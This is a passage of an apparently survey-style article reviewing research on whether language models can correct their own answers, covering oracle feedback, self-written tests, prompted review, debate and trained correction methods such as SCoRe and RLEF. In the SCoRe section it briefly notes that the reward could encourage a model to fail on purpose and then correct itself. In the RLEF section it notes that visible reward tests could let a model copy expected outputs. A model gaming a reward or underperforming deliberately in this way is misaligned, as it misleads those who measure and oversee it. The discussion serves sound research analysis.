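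This is oracle feedback, and one of the paper's examples shows that it can reveal the answer. The question is which of two musicians has belonged to more bands. The model names one and is told that this is incorrect, which leaves only the other. On its second try, it counts seven bands for each man, then names the other one, which the answer key marks correct.

Word-for-word grading can also mislead the model. In Ozer and colleagues' rerun, the model correctly named a brewery as "Stone Brewing Co", but the answer key had "Stone Brewing". After being told it was wrong, the model kept searching for a different answer and had run out of time by the fifth attempt. Over five attempts, GPT-3.5's score rose from 32% to 44% in this rerun, compared with 34% to 51% in the original.

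The oracle objection applies to the size of these gains, but not to every comparison on HotPotQA. In one ablation, Shinn and colleagues gave the model its previous attempt, with or without a written reflection on it. Both versions had the same verdicts from the answer key, so the key can't account for the 8 points that the reflections added. The sample was small, though, at 100 questions.

For code, Shinn and colleagues describe a loop that uses only tests the model writes itself, and they stress that this entitles them to report their scores as pass@1. If this description is accurate, the oracle objection doesn't apply. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, stating that Reflexion takes its feedback from self-written tests but uses the benchmark's hidden tests to decide whether to attempt a repair. Ozer and colleagues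 also write that they ran each solution against the hidden tests, though they may mean only the final scoring.

Reflexion's accuracy fell on MBPP Python, which is evidence that hidden tests did not decide when it retried, at least on that benchmark. If they had, Reflexion would have kept every correct first draft, and its accuracy could have fallen only if the single-attempt baseline came from a separate run that happened to score higher. Its HumanEval score rose, which could have happened whether or not hidden tests triggered the retries. If they did trigger them there, the fair baseline for one retry would be pass@2 rather than a single attempt.

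### How good are self-written tests?

Chen, Tao and colleagues had four models write ten tests for each HumanEval and MBPP problem, then checked the tests against the reference solutions. The inputs were nearly always valid. The expected outputs were right for 77% to 90% of individual tests, but only 44% to 59% of the sets of ten had no wrong outputs. In a loop that accepts only programs that pass every test, one wrong output is enough to reject a correct program.

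The errors cluster on particular problems. GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were right 89.8% of the time. If the errors had been spread at random, about 34% of its test sets would have been error-free, but 59% were. One would expect this if the model misunderstands some tasks and then gets several tests wrong at once.

All four models did worse on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests, when they revised their programs after seeing the failed tests, without a separate reflection step. After one round, GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 84.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 89.0% to 81.1%. Telling the models only that the program was incorrect did less damage in three of the four cases. Details about a failed test help if the test is correct, but steer the model towards the wrong output if it isn't.

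The results were better on harder problems. These are GPT-4o's on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, after one round:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 89.3% | 33.1% | 6.0% |
| Share of rejected programs that were right | 87% | 30% | 6% |
| Change with only a verdict, in points | +0.6 | +8.0 | 0.0 |
| Change with details of the failed tests | −3.8 | +2.9 | +2.6 |

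On the easy problems, nearly all the programs that failed the tests were correct, because few programs were wrong (the base-rate effect from the first section). A stronger model therefore needs better tests just to keep its score from falling. GPT-4o kept most of its correct programs when it received only a verdict, which partly supports Shinn and colleagues' hope that a model can overrule a bad test. Llama 3 70B was less robust, losing 6.3 points on the easy problems with only a verdict and 15.7 with details.

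Chen, Tao and colleagues got better results by not showing the model whether the tests passed or what output was expected. The model saw only the values of the variables as the program ran on the test inputs, and had to judge whether they made sense. Models write test inputs well but often get the expected outputs wrong, so this method uses only the inputs.

Newer studies of test writing also find high error rates, mostly for tests of existing software. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40% to 50% of generated tests were usable. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the share of invalid tests is often 34% to 62%, and raised the share of valid tests by 7% to 19% by enforcing consistency while the model wrote them. These figures aren't directly comparable with those above because they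 include tests that don't compile, which a loop like Reflexion can discard before they do harm.

A valid test can still be too weak to catch a bug. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by models miss bugs much more often in human code than in model-written code. Reflexion has the easier task because its tests only need to catch a model's errors. But the review *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), which covers 178 publications, treats correct expected outputs as a central challenge, because a test's expected output can match the output of a faulty program.

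Programming agents now often decide whether to write tests, and the choice seems to matter little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote test files for 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote them for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%.

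Such comparisons could reflect many other differences between the models, so the same team changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The models changed their behaviour on 37% to 93% of the tasks. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The cost changed substantially for three of the models. The agents could still run a project's existing tests, written by people, which may have made the agents' own tests less necessary.

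The agents' test files also contained more commands that print values than checks that a value was right. The agents apparently used the tests more to watch the program run than to verify its results, much as in Chen, Tao and colleagues' more successful method.

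## Self-correction by prompting alone: negative results and replies

A model that only rereads its own answer gets no new information, unlike a programming agent, which learns something each time it runs a program, even if its tests are poor. Huang and colleagues tested whether such rereading improves answers to reasoning questions and found that several earlier gains had depended on access to the correct answers.

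### What the answer key contributed

They first reproduced the earlier gains. The model answers a question, responds to the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answers again with that review in its context. The loop runs for at most two rounds and stops early if the answer matches the answer key, as in the earlier work.

GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-4 answered 200 randomly chosen questions from each to save money. Both models also answered the 100 HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, this time without being given any articles.

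With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, a gain of four questions out of 200.

Huang and colleagues compared the CommonSenseQA result with random guessing. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer four remain, and two different guesses will include the right one half the time. Guessing twice would therefore correct half of the 24.2% of answers that were wrong and raise accuracy to 87.9% without any reasoning. GPT-4 reached 85.5% by reviewing its answers, less than the 91.0% it would have reached by guessing. Four guesses would cover every remaining option and bring any model to 100%.

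Guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answer could be any number, but attempting each problem again from scratch might. In another of their experiments, a majority vote over three answers from an earlier version of GPT-3.5 scored 82.5% without the answer key. When a majority is right, at least one of the three answers is right, so making up to three fresh attempts and stopping when one matches the key should do at least about as well. The reviews would then account for little of the 84.3%.

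### Two rounds without the key

Huang and colleagues then removed the key, so that the model reviewed right and wrong answers alike.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
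| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Llama 2 did much worse, falling from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

The accounting equation from the first section implies that, at 75.9% accuracy, revision helps only if the repair rate is more than three times the damage rate. GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its GSM8K answers and spoiled slightly more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

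GPT-4 started with 191 right answers out of 200 and ended with 178. If it repaired none of its nine wrong answers, it broke 13 of its 191 right ones, or 7%. If it repaired all nine, it broke 22, or 12%. Even if it repaired all nine, breaking more than nine right answers would have lowered its score.

GPT-3.5's 34-point drop on CommonSenseQA means that it changed at least 45% of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them. GPT-3.5 also replaced right answers with wrong ones in arithmetic. In one problem, it had to work out how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75, but when prompted to look for problems, it reported a mistake and changed its answer to $37.50.

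"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" explains its negative results by arguing that the first prompt already asks for the best answer the model can give. The review prompt adds no information about the question, but it can still pull the model away from that answer. Other feedback prompts gave similar results on GSM8K. The paper accepts that some wording might raise the score on a particular benchmark, but argues that choosing the wording by its results brings in outside information, and that the same effort could go into improving the first prompt.

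The model version also mattered. The experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because an earlier one almost always judged its first answer correct, so it would rarely have changed a right answer to a wrong one or corrected a mistake.

### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Earlier work had reported large gains from debate on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues ran the same prompts on the full test set with three copies of GPT-3.5 and compared the result with a majority vote over the same number of responses. A single response scored 76.7%.

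| Responses generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The second round of debate did not improve the score, while three more votes raised it by 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a kind of vote in which the model, rather than a count, decides the winner. Debate may work less well than counting votes because copies of the model that have read one another's answers no longer make independent errors.

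### Planning problems and puzzles

GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose problems that GPT-4 usually failed and that a simple program could check:

- Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24
- graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours
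- Blocksworld, which asks for a plan to rearrange stacks of blocks
- Mystery Blocksworld, the same task with the names disguised.

In a self-critique loop, GPT-4 writes a first answer, then repeatedly judges the answer, criticizes it, and uses the criticism to revise it. Stechly and colleagues replaced or removed the judging, criticism, and revision steps in turn, with 100 problems per task and up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

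| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges and criticises | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program gives only a verdict | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program checks up to 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Program checks up to 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
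| Majority vote over 15 attempts | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

GPT-4's errors in judging answers largely explain the second row. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop kept rewriting good answers until the rounds ran out. In ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones, and self-critique gained 15 points. Even in this mostly negative study, prompting alone worked on the task where the model judged both right and wrong answers tolerably well.

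When GPT-4 checked expressions that all equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct. Its criticisms of graph colourings often mentioned edges that didn't exist.

When a sound program judged its answers, GPT-4 did about as well by trying again without seeing its failures as it did with criticism, so most of the gain didn't require criticism. Fresh attempts also use fewer prompt tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

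Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of detail in the feedback makes very little difference, but their Blocksworld results are an exception. Accuracy there rose to 87% when the feedback identified the first error, compared with 60% for a right-or-wrong verdict alone and 72% for 25 fresh attempts.

Voting hardly helped, since these problems have many correct solutions and even correct attempts rarely agree.

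### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and error correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake in each. Annotators without special expertise marked four of the five kinds by hand and agreed almost perfectly.

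The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time. It did best when prompted separately about each step. But across the models, more checking also led to more false alarms on sound solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check is another chance to report a nonexistent mistake. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it will reject about 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

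The model then received the marked location of the mistake and corrected the solution from there. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few correct answers became wrong. This is again oracle feedback, because the marks show which solutions contain a mistake as well as where it is. A small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a large prompted model did, which suggests a way to locate them without an oracle.

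In the Self-Refine experiments, the models corrected only about 6% to 13% of their wrong answers when they were told, based on the answer key, that an answer was wrong. Knowing where a mistake is may be much more useful than knowing only that the answer is wrong, though the tasks and methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

Later models seem better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) retested the benchmark with reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, and reported an emerging ability to identify errors. The solutions still came from PaLM 2, so this is evidence about checking another model's work.

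Kamoi and colleagues examined which published successes were fair tests. They required that the system use no answer key, and that its first answer be the best the model could produce with the information available for revision. A system that searches the web only when revising fails the second condition, because it could have searched before answering. In major studies up to May 2024, they found no fair demonstration that prompting alone works on general tasks.

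Prompting alone may be enough for self-correction when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In other cases, self-correction needed reliable outside feedback or large-scale training, often with more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues also class Game of 24 as an easily checked task, but GPT-4's score on it fell from 5% to 3% when the model judged its own answers. A task that a program can check easily can still be hard for a particular model to check reliably.

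### Did the review prompt cause the damage?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that "find problems" implies that problems exist. They used a neutral prompt instead, asking the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero so that chance would not change a verdict. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of questions.

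| | First answer | After "find problems" | After the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

This is good evidence that the wording caused most of the damage. The remaining gain is 0.6 to 1.1 points and requires two extra calls to the model. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 rose from 77.6% to 77.9% and GPT-4 from 94.5% to 95.0%. GPT-3.5's largest gain was on HotPotQA, from 31% to 47%, but that set has only 100 questions.

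Liu and colleagues think that asking a model to review its answer helps in the same way as asking it to explain its reasoning, because both give it more text to work from. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 scored 75.4% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining itself, and 75.9% after it reviewed those answers. It also scored 75.9% without any review when the first prompt asked for an explanation.

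Some Qwen 2.5 models gained much more. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 83.6% to 88.9% and the 14-billion one from 74.5% to 88.6%. But both started below the 3-billion model, which started at 85.2%. Many of their first attempts therefore probably failed for a reason other than difficulty, such as the format of the answers.

### Recovering from planted errors

A model can also correct itself before it has finished answering. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, for example by changing an overtime rate from 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5, and the first model continued as if the error were its own. These are the shares of problems solved with and without the planted error:

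| | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH500, no error | MATH500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Silver and colleagues stress that models without special reasoning training sometimes recovered. Llama, for instance, identified the rate of 1.2 given in the problem and recalculated. But the two large models without this training failed more than half of the altered GSM8K problems, while R1 recovered almost completely.

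Planted errors may be unusually easy to notice, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, because they are unlike the mistakes a model would make itself. Every altered solution contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often a model would wrongly change a correct one.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used planted errors to ask whether models miss mistakes because they lack the knowledge to spot them. The same wrong solution appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, a model accepted "The answer is 3" as its own reply to 1 + 1, but corrected it when the user had written it. The benchmark measures the difference as

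blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own reply than for the same errors in the user's message. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only 28% of them in its own reply. Since the errors are identical, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

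Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common datasets of example answers, the median answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two datasets written by reasoning models are 30 and 170. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. In two smaller models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the model's text from the user's. Shifting this pattern towards the user's side made the models correct more of their "own" errors.

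The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had actually made. When Tsui presented those as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Relabelling recovers some errors, but the models missed the great majority either way. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers tend to accept errors resembling their own.

### Where the negative result still holds

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), who tested five newer models at zero temperature in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task in the table is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), finding true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. The others are open-ended questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each cell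 gives accuracy before and after one revision, in per cent.

| | SAT | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro, or 2.5 Pro for the last column) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

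The SAT gains look like real error correction, since Claude Haiku fixed about 73% of its wrong answers without making any right ones wrong. However, only the second prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one, so a better first prompt might have produced part of the gain, as it did in the constrained-generation task from Self-Refine. A short program can also check a SAT answer perfectly, so nobody has to rely on the model's own check.

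The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are less convincing. DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong answers, but its accuracy still rose by 6.5 points because it started with so few right answers. A model that was mostly guessing again could produce much the same result.

On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and 6.1 on multi-step arithmetic, but fell by 2.5 points on sports questions and 4.3 on film recommendations. Gains tended to be larger on tasks that two judging models rated as easier to verify or as needing more reasoning.

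For grade-school mathematics, the negative result still holds for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small Qwen models in Mirzaei's tests. A neutral prompt can prevent most of the loss in accuracy, but it produces almost no gain. The negative result also holds on tasks that mostly test recall or taste, where the newer models gained little or lost accuracy. It no longer holds for recent models on logic puzzles and other problems whose conditions they can check one at a time. The strongest model gained least, perhaps because it had already corrected many errors while reasoning. Stav and colleagues did not test code. They also left comparisons with repeated sampling and voting to later work, so solving the problem again might have helped as much as reviewing the first answer.

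## Training a model to correct itself

Prompted self-correction mostly failed on mathematics because models broke about as many right answers as they fixed wrong ones. Training can directly change how often a model does each. It can reward revisions that turn a wrong answer into a right one, or use them as examples to imitate, and it can penalize revisions that do the opposite. This requires an answer key, but only during training.

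### A separate corrector

In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) left the generator unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite its drafts. For word problems, the drafts were short Python programs.

1. Sample several programs for each training problem. Score a program 1 if it outputs the right answer and 0 if not.
2. Pair each worse program with a better one for the same problem.
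3. Train the corrector to turn the worse program into the better one.
4. Add the corrector's own rewrites to the pool and repeat.

In step 3, the chance of picking a pair (y, y′) is proportional to exp(α·(v(y′) − v(y)) + β·s(y, y′)), where v is the score, s measures how similar the two programs are, and α and β weight the score improvement and the similarity. Similarity matters because a pair of unrelated programs would teach the corrector to ignore the draft and start again. In one successful correction, the draft program calculated the time Jennifer spends grooming two dogs over 30 days in minutes, and the corrector added a division by 60 to convert it to hours.

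When the drafting model and the corrector each had 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.6% to 21.3% if the corrector rewrote every draft, and to 24.2% if an oracle sent it only the wrong ones. Neither model sampled at random, so the 3-point difference should come from correct drafts that the corrector made wrong. That is about a third of the correct drafts, while the corrector fixed about 17% of the wrong ones. Accuracy still more than doubled because few drafts were correct to begin with.

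The same small corrector raised a much larger GPT-3 model from 36.8% to 45.0%, again with the oracle. The 45.9% that Self-Refine's appendix uses for comparison also comes from this oracle setting. It isn't clear how much the drafts contributed. Two weak generators, at 7.0% and 8.6%, both ended up at about 24%, as one might expect if the corrector was mostly solving the problems itself. Welleck and colleagues compared the system with a single attempt by the generator, not several fresh ones.

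### Why imitating good corrections is not enough

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted one model that could answer and revise without outside information. They first tried supervised training, in which the model imitates examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered MATH problems, was told its solution might contain an error, and answered again.

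One method, STaR, kept only the runs in which a wrong first answer led to a right second one. The other, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with right ones, much as Welleck and colleagues had done, but trained a single model. Kumar and colleagues also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from their published counts. The last row shows their own method, SCoRe.

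| | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Supervised training could stop the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but mostly by teaching it to leave its answers unchanged. Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why this training didn't teach self-correction well. The first is distribution shift: the training examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own. The second is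 behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then barely edits it.

Because the model practises on its own attempts, reinforcement learning removes the first problem but not the second. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model that answers well the first time and repeats its answer gets as much reward as one that learns to correct itself.

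### Rewarding the improvement

SCoRe makes the easy way out less attractive in two stages.

In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can therefore earn more reward only by learning to revise its first answer.

In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward *r*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second attempt also earns a bonus of α·(r₂ − r₁), where α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the totals are:

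| First answer → second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With the bonus, a model scores lower for changing a correct answer to a wrong one than for being wrong both times. The bonus also seems to reward cheating, since a model that failed on purpose and then corrected itself would score higher than one that was right twice. MATH results show no sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%, while skipping the first training stage lowered it to 61.4%.

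Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The experiments in the previous section suggest that a neutral prompt might have prevented many of those changes without any training. A stricter comparison is with the same model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which scored 61.8%. SCoRe scored 64.4%, a gain of 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems, but it takes two calls instead of one.

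On code, the gain was larger and came mostly from repair. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, without showing it any test results. After training, its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% before training. Training also raised the repair rate from 17% to 32%. Pair-SFT was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing a set of programs written by another model, PaLM 2, but it made its own programs worse, which is another example of distribution shift.

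SCoRe also gained more from revising solutions than from sampling more of them, which Self-Refine, a prompting method, had failed to do. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, a majority vote over fresh solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 and revising each once raised it by 10.5.

### Practising with test results

SCoRe gives the model no feedback between its two attempts. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to use the results of running their programs on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming-competition problems. The model writes a program, the system runs it on the problem's public tests, and any failures go back to the model as text. Once a program passes the public tests or the model has made three attempts, hidden tests determine the reward, which is +1 if the last program passes every test and −1 if it doesn't. Replies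 without valid code get a smaller penalty of 0.2.

Keeping the reward tests hidden matters. A model that could see all of them might learn to copy the expected outputs into its program.

The table compares three independent attempts with up to three attempts linked by feedback, in per cent of CodeContests test problems solved.

| | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
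| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Before training, feedback gave almost no advantage over the same number of independent attempts. The models often returned the same program despite the error messages. After training, feedback gave the larger model an advantage of about 10 points. The smaller model's advantage was 6 points, partly because training made its independent attempts worse. Supervised training on successful runs did not help on the test problems, which agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found.

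Gehring and colleagues tested whether the models used the feedback by replacing it with results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired fewer programs, and the shortfall grew with the number of turns. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. So the feedback guides the repairs, and some of the benefit comes from trying more varied programs.

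The gains shrink in two other settings. When the 70B model generated 100 programs per problem and could submit ten, training raised its score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. The gain may be small because reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike. On HumanEval+, feedback raised the 70B model's score by 1.8 points both before and after training. Its overall score rose by about 5 points, so training improved the programs it wrote but not its use of feedback.

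### Dividing a budget between revisions and fresh attempts

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how to use a fixed number of generated solutions. They trained a PaLM 2 model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They chose wrong answers whose text resembled the right one. The trained model could revise its answer dozens of times, with its latest four answers in context each time.

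Snell and colleagues' model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next step. The earlier attempts in its training data were all wrong, so it was never trained to leave a right answer unchanged. STaR and the 2022 corrector, which also learned only from revisions that improved an answer, made about as many right answers wrong, though Pair-SFT did not. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a trained verifier to choose among all the answers in the chain instead of simply returning the last one, so their system combines correction with selection.

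With that safeguard, revisions in sequence narrowly beat the same number of independent solutions on MATH500. With 128 solutions per problem, using the whole budget for revisions worked best on the easiest problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and independent solutions. This makes sense if a first attempt at an easy problem is usually nearly right, whereas a hard problem may need a different approach. Extra computation helped little on the hardest problems.

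Adapting the split to each problem's difficulty could match plain best-of-N with a quarter of the solutions, for example 64 instead of 256. But Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 sampled solutions per problem and, as they acknowledge, did not count the compute this took. The method saves compute overall only if someone can estimate difficulty with much less of it.

### Revision inside one long answer

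Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 on problems with checkable answers. These models often stop to check their work or change plans, so self-correction is a natural explanation for their accuracy.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often eight reasoning models corrected their answers on five sets of mathematics problems. They had another model mark every place where a solution reached a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the next. More than 90% of the passages after the first candidate confirmed the answer already reached, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. These later passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

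Those few points aren't negligible for a strong model. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the detector stopped it in the right places, the later checking had fixed about a fifth of the wrong first answers, net of any right answers it changed to wrong ones. The method also misses corrections made before the first candidate, such as catching a slip halfway through the algebra. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracked solutions to problems from a hard competition every thousand tokens or so and found that the chance of a right answer generally rose over the course of the successful ones, with occasional reversals.

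Training, too, seems to improve mainly the first answer. Reinforcement learning raised two models' first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but increased the contribution of later checking by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues also finetuned ordinary models on solutions and found that they became no better at fixing wrong answers, whether none or all of the solutions contained successful corrections.

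Another worry is that a model will abandon a right answer if it keeps reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model would have answered correctly if stopped, and let it continue four times from each. It lost the right answer 3.6% of the time on average, and at 348 of the points it kept the right answer all four times. In a harsher test, they inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and giving a false one. The model was then right 32% of the time if it had to answer immediately, and 94% of the time if it could keep reasoning.

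This seems to conflict with the common finding that accuracy falls as solutions get longer. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the fall to easy problems finishing early, which leaves harder ones among the solutions still running. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished solutions fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The solutions that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but those that finished were more often right, and losing them lowered the average by 24.4 points. Even an oracle that stopped every solution at its best moment would have gained only about 2 points.

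The same caution applies to *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, in which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy in over a million solutions, mostly by small models they had trained themselves. They found such changes in about 6% of solutions. On MATH500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it didn't. Much of that gap arises because the model changed strategy more often on harder problems, and allowing for differences between problems cuts it to about 8 points. The remaining gap may only mean that models change strategy when a solution is already going wrong.

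A model may also change course too late. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step of a solution is wrong, the final answer is usually wrong too. *Re²* (2026) therefore trains a model to abandon a bad start and solve the problem again. With ordinary reinforcement learning, wrong solutions grew noticeably longer than right ones as the model tried to patch them, but this did not happen with *Re²*.

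### Does another round help?

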